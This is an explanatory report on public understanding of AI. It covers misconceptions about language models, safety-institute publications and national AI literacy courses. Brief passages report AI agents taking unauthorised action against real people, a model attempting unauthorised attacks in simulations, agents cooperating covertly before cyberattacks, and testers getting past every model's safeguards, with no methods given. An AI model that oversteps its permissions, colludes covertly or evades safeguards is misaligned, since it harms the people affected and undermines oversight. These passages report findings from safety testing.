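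The distinction between a language model and a product like ChatGPT matters when someone wants to know whether a chatbot has access to today's news or where it stores their medical questions. Facts about the model won't answer either question, so they have to ask about the product. VandeHei told his readers that ChatGPT is not exactly a language model but that they needn't worry much about the difference, which is sensible advice for a first conversation.

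How people work with the product also matters. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctors and the AI each assessed the case separately before the AI combined the two assessments. These doctors then scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

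### Is "it only predicts the next word" misleading?

Lin agrees that a language model works by predicting the next word, but he objects to the conclusion people draw from this, that a system trained to predict text can't do anything much harder than finish a sentence. The claim that a model "only predicts the next word" is the first of the six misconceptions he discusses, and many teachers will be tempted to offer it as the whole explanation.

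His main example is GeneGPT, which let a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. This result only partly supports him. It shows that a product can do far more than the model inside it, but a sceptic could attribute the gain to the databases.

A test in which models can't use tools gives better evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The strictest measure was the chance that a model would answer every question in a group correctly on each of four tries.

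Many models can write out their working before they answer, and they produce it token by token like everything else. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, scored 8% on the strict measure when it wrote no working and about 45% when it wrote a lot. On mathematical and rule-following questions, more working raised the score of the larger Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 97.5%. Both models were next-token predictors however much working they wrote, so people can't judge how well a model will do from that description alone.

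The slogan does help to explain one kind of failure. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had altered the riddle's key condition. A person who thinks of the model as a predictor of text might well see that coming, since the usual answer follows the usual riddle so often in the training text. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which the slogan does nothing to explain. (These shares are approximate, because Kelly and colleagues used another language model to sort the errors.)

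Lin is right about the word "only". "It predicts the next word" is a good opening sentence for a lesson, provided the teacher goes on to explain further training, written reasoning and tools. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) goes further, arguing that accounts which say AI only predicts the next word have left the public far less able to understand what is happening in AI. Testing that claim would require experiments on readers.

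### The other five misconceptions

A language model assigns probabilities to many continuations, including rare ones, and the user sees only the one that the program drew. In the Australian example, Perth either almost never appears or appears one time in eight, depending on the temperature. People also describe language models as the average of the internet, which leaves out this range, although pretraining does favour common patterns and default settings often produce bland text.

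When developers add a way to check results, a system can also search through unusual ideas and keep the good ones. Lin mentions AlphaEvolve, which worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution for most and improved on several. The belief still contains a useful warning. In one experiment he cites, readers judged stories written with AI help to be individually more creative, but the stories were also more like each other.

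The belief that a model only memorises its training data is similar to the idea that it works like a database. Models can reproduce famous passages and standard legal wording almost exactly, which raises real privacy and copyright problems. But most output recombines patterns from many sources. Lin suggests asking whether each piece of output is in fact a copy or nearly one. He adds that a reader who looks only for copied sentences will miss a borrowed argument.

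On memory, people make opposite mistakes. Some think that a chatbot learns from every conversation and remembers them all, while others think it forgets everything. Lin separates three places where information can be:

- The weights hold a compressed and imperfect trace of the training data, and they stay fixed while people use the model.
- The current text, including the conversation so far, is available to the model only while it fits within a length limit.
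- The company's own storage, such as logs and user profiles, lies outside the model, and the product can insert parts of it into a later conversation.

If a woman tells a chatbot about her diagnosis on Monday and it mentions the diagnosis on Friday, the product has almost certainly saved a note rather than changed the model's weights. She may be able to delete the note, but the company may also have kept a log of the conversation and may use it to train a future model. For privacy, it is much more useful to ask where the information is and who can read it than whether "the AI" remembers.

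Further training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, but another misconception is that it adds a removable safety filter to a neutral model. Filters do exist, but they are separate from this training. The model was also not neutral beforehand, since its earlier training text had gaps and biases. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its official app had filters that interrupted answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but part of the censorship was in the weights. That part was not permanent, since outside groups later retrained or edited the model so that it answered these questions and kept most of its reasoning ability.

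The last misconception also has two opposite forms: that language models think as people do, and that they understand nothing. Lin advises asking which tasks a system can do reliably, and describing it without mentioning beliefs or desires. This works well for most purposes, including assigning blame. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer false information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the idea that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

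His flat claim that these systems have no conscious experience is weaker. A public course can present the question as disputed and explain that a chatbot's warm or wounded tone is poor evidence either way, because companies train models to produce a certain style.

### What researchers cannot yet explain

Engineers designed every step described so far, and anyone with access to a model can read all its weights, so "nobody knows how AI works" is too sweeping. But engineers usually can't translate those billions of numbers into reasons for a particular answer. In the example, they could say exactly how a score of 3 becomes 71%, but they might not be able to say why Canberra got a 3.

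VandeHei presents this ignorance clearly and calls it undisputed. However, he attributes it partly to a model "randomly decid[ing] its output". The random draw is one of the best understood steps, and the inner workings of a model that always chose its most likely token would be just as mysterious.

Researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to fill the gap. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. When they had it complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared inside the model before it produced "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the Texas pattern had helped cause the original answer.

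The same work is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's explanation of how it works. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations side by side, one for the approximate total and one for the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers' methods gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those were partial.

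It isn't yet clear whether models can ever report accurately on their own workings. In November 2026 Quanta Magazine described research that tests this by injecting "thoughts" into a model. Roughly, the researchers add the pattern for a concept to the model's internal activity and see whether the model reports it. Until such work gives a firmer answer, a user who asks a chatbot why it said something should treat the reply like any other generated text.

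Failures can be just as hard to explain. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants produced 11 failures combined, although reviewers had confirmed that all four followed the same logic. Teaching this case would show people that a model that answers one question correctly may still fail a similar one.

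### How quickly lessons go out of date

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (March 2025) put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

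The horizon appears to have grown about 32-fold in 20 months, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ. A slide from early 2025 stating that AI can do tasks that take a programmer about an hour would now be badly wrong.

The new figure is also easy to misuse. A time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI system can run by itself, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The human times are closer to those of a new recruit than to those of someone who knows the project. When a system succeeds half the time overall, its results can still vary a lot between tasks. GPT-5, an older model, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks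 near its limit, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Making a task ten times longer doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

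For now, a good lesson should include the limits of current models. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

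Guessing matters more to ordinary users. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. This means that when the model could not answer a question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. A journalist could easily misreport this as a claim that 59% of its answers are false. A hypothetical model with the same rate that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline about 16.

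Changes in AI's reliability have made it harder to teach. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of the easy questions correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% on a stricter measure that requires 16 correct answers in a row. Individual human testers got 91% of a comparable set right. The questions are harder for AI than everyday ones because the researchers kept only those that some earlier model had failed.

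A few years ago, a teacher could show a class an AI mistake within minutes. A student who tries one of the best models now may see it succeed every time and decide that warnings about AI mistakes are out of date. The risk has shifted towards people who use AI often, or who set it to do the same job thousands of times without checking the results.

### What lasts and what needs revision

Course designers can plan for this by separating explanations that should stay accurate for several generations of models from claims about what current models can do. The intervals below are judgments based on the evidence above.

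| Content | When to revise it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent, confident answer can be false | Rarely | Products that reliably show when an answer is doubtful |
| A model builds its reply from probabilities, token by token | Every few years | A switch to models that generate text in another way |
| Further training changes the model itself | Every few years | New training methods |
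| Information can be in the weights, the current text or the company's storage | Rarely for the principle, every few months for particular products | New privacy settings and memory features |
| Researchers can't fully explain most answers | Every year | Progress in interpretability |
| Typical mistakes, such as miscounting objects in a picture | With each generation of models | New test results |
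| The length and kind of task that AI can complete | Every few months | New measurements, or new tools for agents |
| Error rates for named models | With each release, or leave them out | Any update to the model |

Content in the last three rows needs a date and examples that a teacher can replace without rewriting the course. A teacher who wants to show a current mistake should test it on the day of the class, on the product the students use.

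## What do AI safety institutes publish for the public?

Safety institutes test what current AI systems can do, so teachers and other readers might look to them for up-to-date facts. Britain's institute has published the most test results. It also helps run an international review of the science, which has the fullest explanation of how AI works. Canada's institute has begun with a single blog post.

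### Britain's trends report and blog

For its first two years, the UK AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. In December 2025 it released a selection of them because it believed the public needed "accessible, data-driven insights" into advanced AI, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading models and is meant for governments, industry and the public.

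The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists better public understanding as one reason for publishing, alongside building trust and drawing attention to the institute's technical work. It doesn't explain how the government would find out whether public understanding had improved.

Readers can choose between a short factsheet, a blog post with five findings, and the full report, which has 25 charts, a list of limitations and a glossary. Some findings need no technical background to understand. The institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. A separate survey of nearly 2,500 voters found that 32% of chatbot users had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which the institute equates with 13% of eligible voters.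 A newspaper could accurately report either percentage, so readers need to know which group it refers to.

Other parts are much harder to follow. Readers need to understand standard errors or a logarithmic scale of computing power to interpret several of the charts. In the summary, the institute also defines a cybersecurity "apprentice" as someone with less than a year's experience, but the glossary definition is one to three years, so it isn't clear what a model has achieved when it completes half of the apprentice-level tasks.

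The report covers what models can do but has little on how they work. The glossary defines a large language model as one "designed to process and generate human-like text", which wouldn't correct anyone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

The AI Security Institute promised regular editions of the report, but by late October 2026 its blog listed no second one. Newer posts had made parts of the first edition out of date. In that edition, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026 the institute wrote that this length was doubling every few months and that the pace had quickened.

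Most of the blog is for specialists, with posts on software for evaluators and methods of monitoring AI agents. A few posts address questions that ordinary users might ask, such as whether an AI system will admit that it is an AI, or how the phrasing of a question affects a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In 2026 the institute also disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, an incident few outsiders could have discovered. It later published an investigation of why this happened.

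### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific review of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and its AI safety institute provided the secretariat for the first full edition, Bengio (2025). Two shorter updates followed that year, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) describes the second.

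The latest full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the independent writers had the final say over the content. Staff at the British institute and at Mila, the Montréal institute, ran the secretariat.

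The report is meant for policymakers, who have to decide what to do about AI before the evidence is complete. It doesn't recommend particular policies. The main text runs to about 150 pages, with more than 1,400 references. Readers with less time can use the three-page executive summary, a page on what has changed since the last edition, and the box of main points at the start of each section.

The first chapter is probably the most useful part for a teacher. Bengio and colleagues describe the six stages in which a company builds an AI system, from collecting data to updating the finished product, and distinguish the model GPT-5 from the product ChatGPT. They also give an example that a class could discuss without knowing any computer science, in which two systems answer a riddle about something dark in the morning that is ground and then drowned. One system answered immediately that it was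 a sugar cube and justified this confidently. The other wrote out its reasoning, considered a pencil and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean.

Parts of the same chapter soon became outdated. It uses evidence published before December 2025, and its table of things AI could not do includes mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. AI systems have since solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, so a teacher who handed out the table now would spread a misconception. Its warning about an "evaluation gap" has held up better. Systems often do well in tests and worse in real conditions, which the chapter attributes partly to narrow tasks and to models having seen test questions during training.

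Bengio and colleagues also list public education among the ways a society could protect itself, for instance against fake images and voices. But they found little concrete evidence on how well any of these protections work against harms from AI.

### Canada's first post, and institutes elsewhere

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, in July 2026. The institute counts the public among the blog's readers, but the post is advice for people who test AI. It uses terms such as "construct validity" (whether a test measures what it claims to) and ends with conclusions for evaluators.

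A patient reader could still use it as a checklist for news stories about AI. The institute wants evaluators to state what a test was for, how it worked, which model they tested and with what settings, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest. The British trends report falls short on one of these points because it doesn't identify the models behind its charts.

The clearest passage for a general reader is about uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the Canadian institute explains, its score on other sets of similar questions could plausibly fall anywhere from 74% to 89%. A rough version of the calculation is:

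margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

Here that gives 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100), or about 7 points either way. The institute's range is slightly lower and matches a more exact formula. A second model that scored 87 might therefore be no better than the first, even though journalists would probably report that it was.

The post belongs to a series by the international network of institutes, which includes those of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, but not India's. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has also completed its first guidance document, for outside evaluators. Singapore's institute contributed a post on how evaluators should test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI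 safety report 2026* (2025) introduces the international review to local readers and describes its purpose as supporting informed policymaking. None of these publications is a guide for the public.

### What a reader needs to know about one result

The British institute found that AI models now beat experts with PhDs by "up to 60%" on its biology questions. Many readers would take this to mean that a model gets 60% of the questions right, or that it scores 60 percentage points more than the experts. It means neither. The experts scored 38%, and the 60% is a proportion of that:

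best model's score = 38% × 1.6 = about 61%

The best model lost about 39% of the marks, and the experts lost 62%. "Up to" refers to the best result, not to models in general.

The experts' low score doesn't mean that biologists know little biology, because the institute made the questions difficult on purpose and some of the experts may not have worked in a laboratory recently. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as designing experiments and laboratory techniques. Its comparison group consisted of people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, which could include four years in biosecurity policy.

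If each answer is either right or wrong, the rough formula gives a margin of about 6 points for 61% on 280 questions. The experts' average is also uncertain, but a 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the institute's choice of questions.

The result is harder to interpret outside the test. The institute averages a model's performance over ten attempts at each question, while an ordinary user usually asks once and may not be able to tell whether the answer is good. The institute also sometimes tests versions with different safeguards from the public ones, so a public chatbot might refuse a question that the tested version answered. Doing biology also takes more than knowledge. Models struggled, for example, to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

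However, the scores do have some practical importance. In another study, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virus experiment. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, compared with those using only the internet. Odds are different from chances, so the increase in the success rate depends on how many people succeeded without AI. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 34%, and if half had succeeded, about 82%. The institute doesn't give the internet group's success rate alongside this result, so readers can't work out how many more people succeeded with AI.

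For a general reader, the biology result could be put like this:

> In tests of AI models released up to October 2025, the best model scored about 61% on a set of difficult biology questions, while human experts scored 38%. The test used written questions and no laboratory work, and the version of the model people use at home may behave differently.

The institute's own summary is less carefully worded. Its first headline is that AI models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology", but the text below it describes chemistry as "fast catching up".

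### Why the institutes leave so much out

The British institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a method that worked across many harmful requests about biology on one model, and more than seven hours on another model released six months later. The public can learn from these results that safeguards are improving but can still fail. Publishing the methods would help attackers, so the institute keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret.

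The Canadian institute recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as other governments would get more, and developers would learn the specific weaknesses they need to fix. It also advises evaluators to hold back many of their test questions, even harmless ones, because a developer could train a model on published questions and make the test useless.

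In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from their international partners, share others, and decide the rest case by case. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but chosen not to release it publicly.

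The institutes also need the companies' cooperation. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American government dropped a request that US companies withhold new models from the British institute. A public information service is insecure if it relies on access that a foreign government can try to interrupt. Depending on companies for access could also make an institute reluctant to embarrass them. There is no direct evidence that this has happened in Britain, and the institute says it left names out of the trends report because it wanted to show general trends. It does name models in separate posts. A September 2026 post reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

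The trends report doesn't name the systems tested, which still limits how readers can use it. The institute found that basic, widely available tricks defeated some recent systems, while others resisted attack for many hours. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager can't tell from the report which systems were easily defeated.

Staffing and readership also limit what the institutes publish for the public. The British institute employs its technical staff to test models and advise governments, and its smaller counterparts have even less time for general readers. Other public bodies can do some of the explaining. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing that didn't require access to unreleased models, introduces the main risks, the disagreements about them and the state of British law in ordinary language.

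The best argument for having the institutes educate the public is that they can learn things a library, school or newspaper can't. They can test a model before its release, try to break its safeguards with the developer's help, and run tests that might be too dangerous for a university. But this applies to only part of what they publish. A university could have carried out the surveys on emotional support and elections, and outside evaluators such as METR also test leading models. The institutes can add the most on safeguards, dangerous capabilities and unreleased systems, but they also have the most to withhold on these subjects.

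### Publishing is not teaching

None of these bodies appears to have tested whether lay readers understand its publications. Even a large readership wouldn't show that they do, since someone can read that models beat experts by 60% and misunderstand what that means.

A teacher can find that out by showing a class the 60% claim, asking everyone to write down what score they think the model got, and then giving them the experts' 38% so they can work it out. Those who wrote 98% would discover their mistake, and the teacher would know to spend more time on percentages. For homework, she could ask them to identify what a new headline about AI leaves out. The institute would provide a trustworthy number for the lesson, explain what it measures, and replace it when it goes out of date.

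## What do national AI literacy programmes teach, and whom do they reach?

Most public teaching about AI comes from universities, research institutes and companies, and governments fund or endorse it. The safety institutes have almost no part in it. The courses range from under half an hour to 60 hours. The newer ones spend much less of their time on how AI works.

### Canada's first course

CIFAR launched Destination AI, Canada's free national course, in August 2023 (CIFAR, 2023), before the country had a safety institute and more than a year before the government gave CIFAR a safety research programme to run. A working group of the government's advisory council on AI had consulted the public in 2021 and recommended a free online course for everyone. Three French organisations helped develop the course: the think tank Institut Montaigne, the online teaching company OpenClassrooms and the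 Abeona foundation. CIFAR then supported an adaptation for Canadians in English and French as part of its work on the federal AI strategy.

The course takes four to five hours and needs no background knowledge. According to CIFAR's *Destination AI*, learners find out what AI is and is not, see behind the scenes of an AI project, are introduced to machine learning and deep learning, and consider AI's effects on work and society. They read, watch videos and answer short quizzes. The teachers included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

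At the launch, CIFAR listed "AI programs are smarter than humans" among the myths the course would debunk. It was reasonable to tell beginners in 2023 that this was a myth. Models now outscore experts on some difficult written tests but still fail at other work, so a teacher would have to specify which tasks and which humans are being compared.

CIFAR offered the course because it had concluded that Canadians were in "play mode" with the new AI tools and were neglecting risks such as bias. It had analysed 6.9 million social media posts that mentioned AI and found almost twice as much positive discussion as negative. Three years later, the federal strategy prescribed much the same training for the opposite reason, that Canadians trust AI too little. Opinion may have changed, or people who post about AI may be keener on it than people who answer surveys.

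CIFAR gives no enrolment figures in its announcement or on its course page, so it is hard to say how many Canadians the course reached.

### The National AI Literacy Initiative

The larger Canadian effort began on 9 September 2026, when the AI minister, Evan Solomon, launched the National AI Literacy Initiative in Edmonton. Amii, the national AI institute there, writes the courses and leads their delivery. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) describes three streams:

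- *Essentials for Students* is a three-hour online course for people at colleges and universities.
- *Essentials for Educators* is a set of six chapters for schoolteachers, with classroom materials. The government scheduled the first chapter for 21 September and the other five for later in the autumn.
- *Essentials for Canadians* is a course for the general public.

The public course is the shortest and the last to launch. Cole (2026), in *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month*, reported that it would take about 90 minutes. Solomon, the minister, said it was for "every Canadian—my mom; anybody". Amii (2026) set the launch for 4 December but added that community organisations would offer the course first, which the minister did not mention. Amii would then use their feedback to prepare a version that anyone could take online in either official language.

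The initiative has a budget of $13 million, and the government expects it to reach up to one million students and more than 50,000 teachers. If it meets both targets, it will spend about $12 per student or teacher, before counting anyone in the public stream. An online course can be that cheap because each extra learner costs almost nothing. Paying a librarian to sit with a beginner costs much more, and people in the public stream will probably need more of that help than those in the other streams.

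The target for teachers seems to have risen from more than 3,000 to 50,000 in three months, though part of the rise probably comes from counting different things. In June, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promised to double teacher training to "more than 3,000 educators", whom it elsewhere describes as trained with AI learning kits in their classrooms. By September, Amii reported that more than 2,370 teachers were using its kits and that it had trained more than 6,600 through professional development, so it had already passed 3,000 on the broader count. The 50,000 target is for teachers who take up the new online course, and Amii aims to reach it by 2031. A teacher who opens one chapter at home and a teacher who runs AI lessons with a kit may both count as educators reached, although the effect on their pupils will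 differ.

The federal government also funds related teaching. The strategy puts $30 million into CanCode, which funds non-profit groups to teach coding, AI and other digital skills to schoolchildren and their teachers. CanCode has more than twice the literacy initiative's budget, though AI is only part of what it covers. Workers and job seekers can find short AI courses through the government's Job Bank website. Amii has a $9 million federal project to train nearly 5,000 energy workers.

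The strategy gives the safety institute another $50 million for research, tracking risks and evaluating models, but the institute has no role in teaching AI literacy. Amii is involved in both efforts, as it is also a partner in CIFAR's safety research. A researcher at Amii could pass test results to a colleague who writes lessons, but neither the strategy nor Amii's launch announcement assigns anyone that job.

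### Inside the three-hour student course

The student course is the best documented of the three, partly because it is older than the federal initiative. Amii first called it Module 0 and built it with a $5 million grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. According to Amii's *AI Workforce Readiness*, that grant runs from 2024 to 2028 and federal funding from 2026 to 2031, so Google.org and the government both fund the programme for two years.

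Amii (2025) divided the course into three sections, on AI literacy, responsible AI and AI in the real world. Saint Mary’s University, a member in Halifax, gives a more useful list of what its students learn:

- what AI is and is not;
- responsible and ethical use;
- how to write effective prompts;
- how to evaluate AI outputs critically.

Students who finish a quiz get a badge. They also have to find and read their institution's rules on using AI. This is sensible, because a student who uses a chatbot well can still break the rules of a course.

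In *Being AI-ready starts here*, Amii tells teaching staff that its course relies on a UNESCO framework for students and uses non-technical analogies. Students don't need to master the technical terms, because the "core competencies" are critical evaluation and prompting, which are both ways of using AI. On the same page, Amii tells students that the course covers AI's core concepts and limitations and is not mainly about how to use generative AI tools. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first better describes what students must be able to do by the end.

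Colleges and universities can add longer materials for particular subjects. Amii's first packages covered financial investment, technical communication, computational biology, early childhood education and nursing. Staff from the member institutions work on these with Amii's teachers. A nursing student could therefore discuss an AI system's mistake in a nursing case, which a general three-hour course can hardly offer.

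The group grew from 29 institutions in October 2025 to 61 by September 2026, when Amii said they represented more than 900,000 students. That figure counts everyone enrolled at a member university, whether or not they take the course. In October 2025 the members represented over 500,000 students, but Amii planned to teach only about 9,000 of them, less than 2%, by the following May.

The federal strategy blurs this distinction by stating that Amii "already trains 125,000 students annually", when Amii's own plan gave that number for 2027 and 2028. Judging whether the initiative has expanded on what came before will require a count of the students who had finished the course by September 2026.

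Amii's staff wrote the lessons, and Amii says they apply to any AI tool, so Google's money doesn't prove that they favour Google. But Google sells AI products, and a course that treats prompting as a core skill helps create customers for any company's AI products. Amii also has a commercial interest, since it sells a subscription to 12 hours of AI courses for $139 a year. Learners who enjoy the free 90-minute course may well buy the subscription.

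### Finland's Elements of AI

Finland began earlier and chose almost the opposite syllabus. In spring 2018 the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course for people with no training in programming or advanced mathematics. MinnaLearn, which grew out of Reaktor's teaching work, now runs it with the university. No AI safety institutes existed at the time, and none has joined since.

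The introductory course has six chapters of three sections each. Aschemann estimates in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that each chapter takes 5 to 10 hours, which puts the whole course at 30 to 60 hours. To earn a certificate, a learner must complete at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half of them right.

In the outline of *Elements of AI*, a course by MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki, the four middle chapters cover problem solving, probability, machine learning and neural networks. They contain 12 of the 18 sections and 18 of the 25 exercises. The other two chapters cover definitions, philosophy and AI's effects on society, and no section in the course is about how to use an AI tool.

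One section teaches naive Bayes classification, a method that can sort spam from ordinary email. The following invented example shows the kind of reasoning involved. Suppose one message in five is spam, so the odds of spam are 1 to 4. The word "prize" appears in 8% of spam and 0.5% of ordinary messages, which makes it 16 times as common in spam. When a message contains the word, the program multiplies:

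new odds = old odds × how many times as common the word is in spam = 1/4 × 16 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The program does the same for every other word in the message. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, although "prize" and "winner" tend to appear together.

A person who has worked through the spam filter example has seen a machine reach an answer by weighing probabilities. That should make them less likely to believe that chatbots look up their answers in a database. But a spam filter is very different from a language model, and none of the 18 section titles mentions language models or chatbots. After 30 hours, a learner could explain how a program classifies email without knowing whether a chatbot remembers last week's conversation.

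During its presidency of the EU in 2019, Finland offered the course free to all Europeans. A Finnish ministry paid for this, according to Digital Watch's *Finland offers AI course for free to EU citizens*, and the European Commission translated the material into the EU's official languages. More than two million people in over 170 countries have signed up. About 40% are women, more than double the average for computer science courses, according to MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki.

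Far fewer people finish Elements of AI than sign up for it. In 2021 the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence reported in *FCAI's Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries* that the completion rate was 15.9%. If that rate still held, two million sign-ups would mean about 320,000 completed courses. The rate varies by country. The Czech organisation prg.ai, in *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*, counted 37,288 enrolments and 11,498 certificates, a rate of 31%.

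About 2% of Finns, roughly 110,000 people, had completed the Elements of AI course by 2021, twice the country's original goal of 1%. The European goal was also 1% (Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*), which is about 4.5 million people in the EU, but the course has had fewer sign-ups than that worldwide. The pandemic delayed its launch in many countries, and it depends on local partners. Aschemann reported in July 2026 that nobody was actively maintaining the Austrian version.

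The related courses MinnaLearn sells are shorter and more practical. *Elements of AI for Business* keeps four of the original course's six chapters and drops the ones on problem solving and probability. The company also promises employers "safe, confident everyday use" from a training course that staff can finish in under 60 minutes. Employers seem to want less theory than the Finnish public accepted in the free course.

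### Britain, the United States, the European Union and India

Britain's main programme is for workers. In January 2026 the government set a target of giving 10 million of them basic AI skills by 2030, and opened free online courses to every adult. The science and technology department, which also houses the AI Security Institute, leads the programme, but technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, supply much of the teaching. Some courses take less than 20 minutes and concentrate on office tasks such as drafting text.

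The American government has mostly issued instructions and guidance, leaving others to write the lessons. In his April 2025 order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, President Trump set up a White House task force and a national student competition. He also told agencies to seek partnerships with companies, universities and charities to produce materials for schools, and to prioritise AI training for teachers in existing grants.

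The Labor Department published a voluntary AI literacy framework for adults in February 2026. It names five areas that training should cover: the principles of AI, its uses, how to direct it, how to evaluate its outputs and how to use it responsibly. Only the first is mainly about how AI works. The framework's effect depends on how many training providers follow it.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It left employers to decide which measures to take. The duty protected workers and the people affected by their decisions, but it gave people outside these organisations, such as retirees, no right to training.

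The Act's article on AI literacy didn't prescribe a course, but companies that sell training have described the duty more strongly. A version of the Elements of AI site stated that the Act makes training "mandatory for all staff using tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the employers' duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so employers should check the current text before buying a course based on an older sales page.

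India has one of the largest targets, at 10 million people. In November 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission launched YUVA AI for All, a free course with six modules that takes about four and a half hours. It covers what AI is, how it is changing study and work, how to use it safely, and examples from India. The mission also set up India's AI safety institute, so the course and the institute have the same parent body, as in Britain.

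### How much is about how AI works?

The estimates below of how courses divide their time are based on published topic lists. They are rough because they give each topic equal weight and because a heading such as "what AI is and is not" could cover anything from a dictionary definition to the training process.

| Course | Length | How AI works | How to use AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI (2018) | 30–60 hours | About two-thirds, or 20–40 hours | No section |
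| Destination AI (2023) | 4–5 hours | Half or more, or 2–3 hours | Not among the listed topics |
| Essentials for Students (2026) | 3 hours | About a quarter, or 45 minutes | About half, or 90 minutes |
| Essentials for Canadians (2026) | 90 minutes | Perhaps a third, or 30 minutes | Perhaps a third, or 30 minutes |

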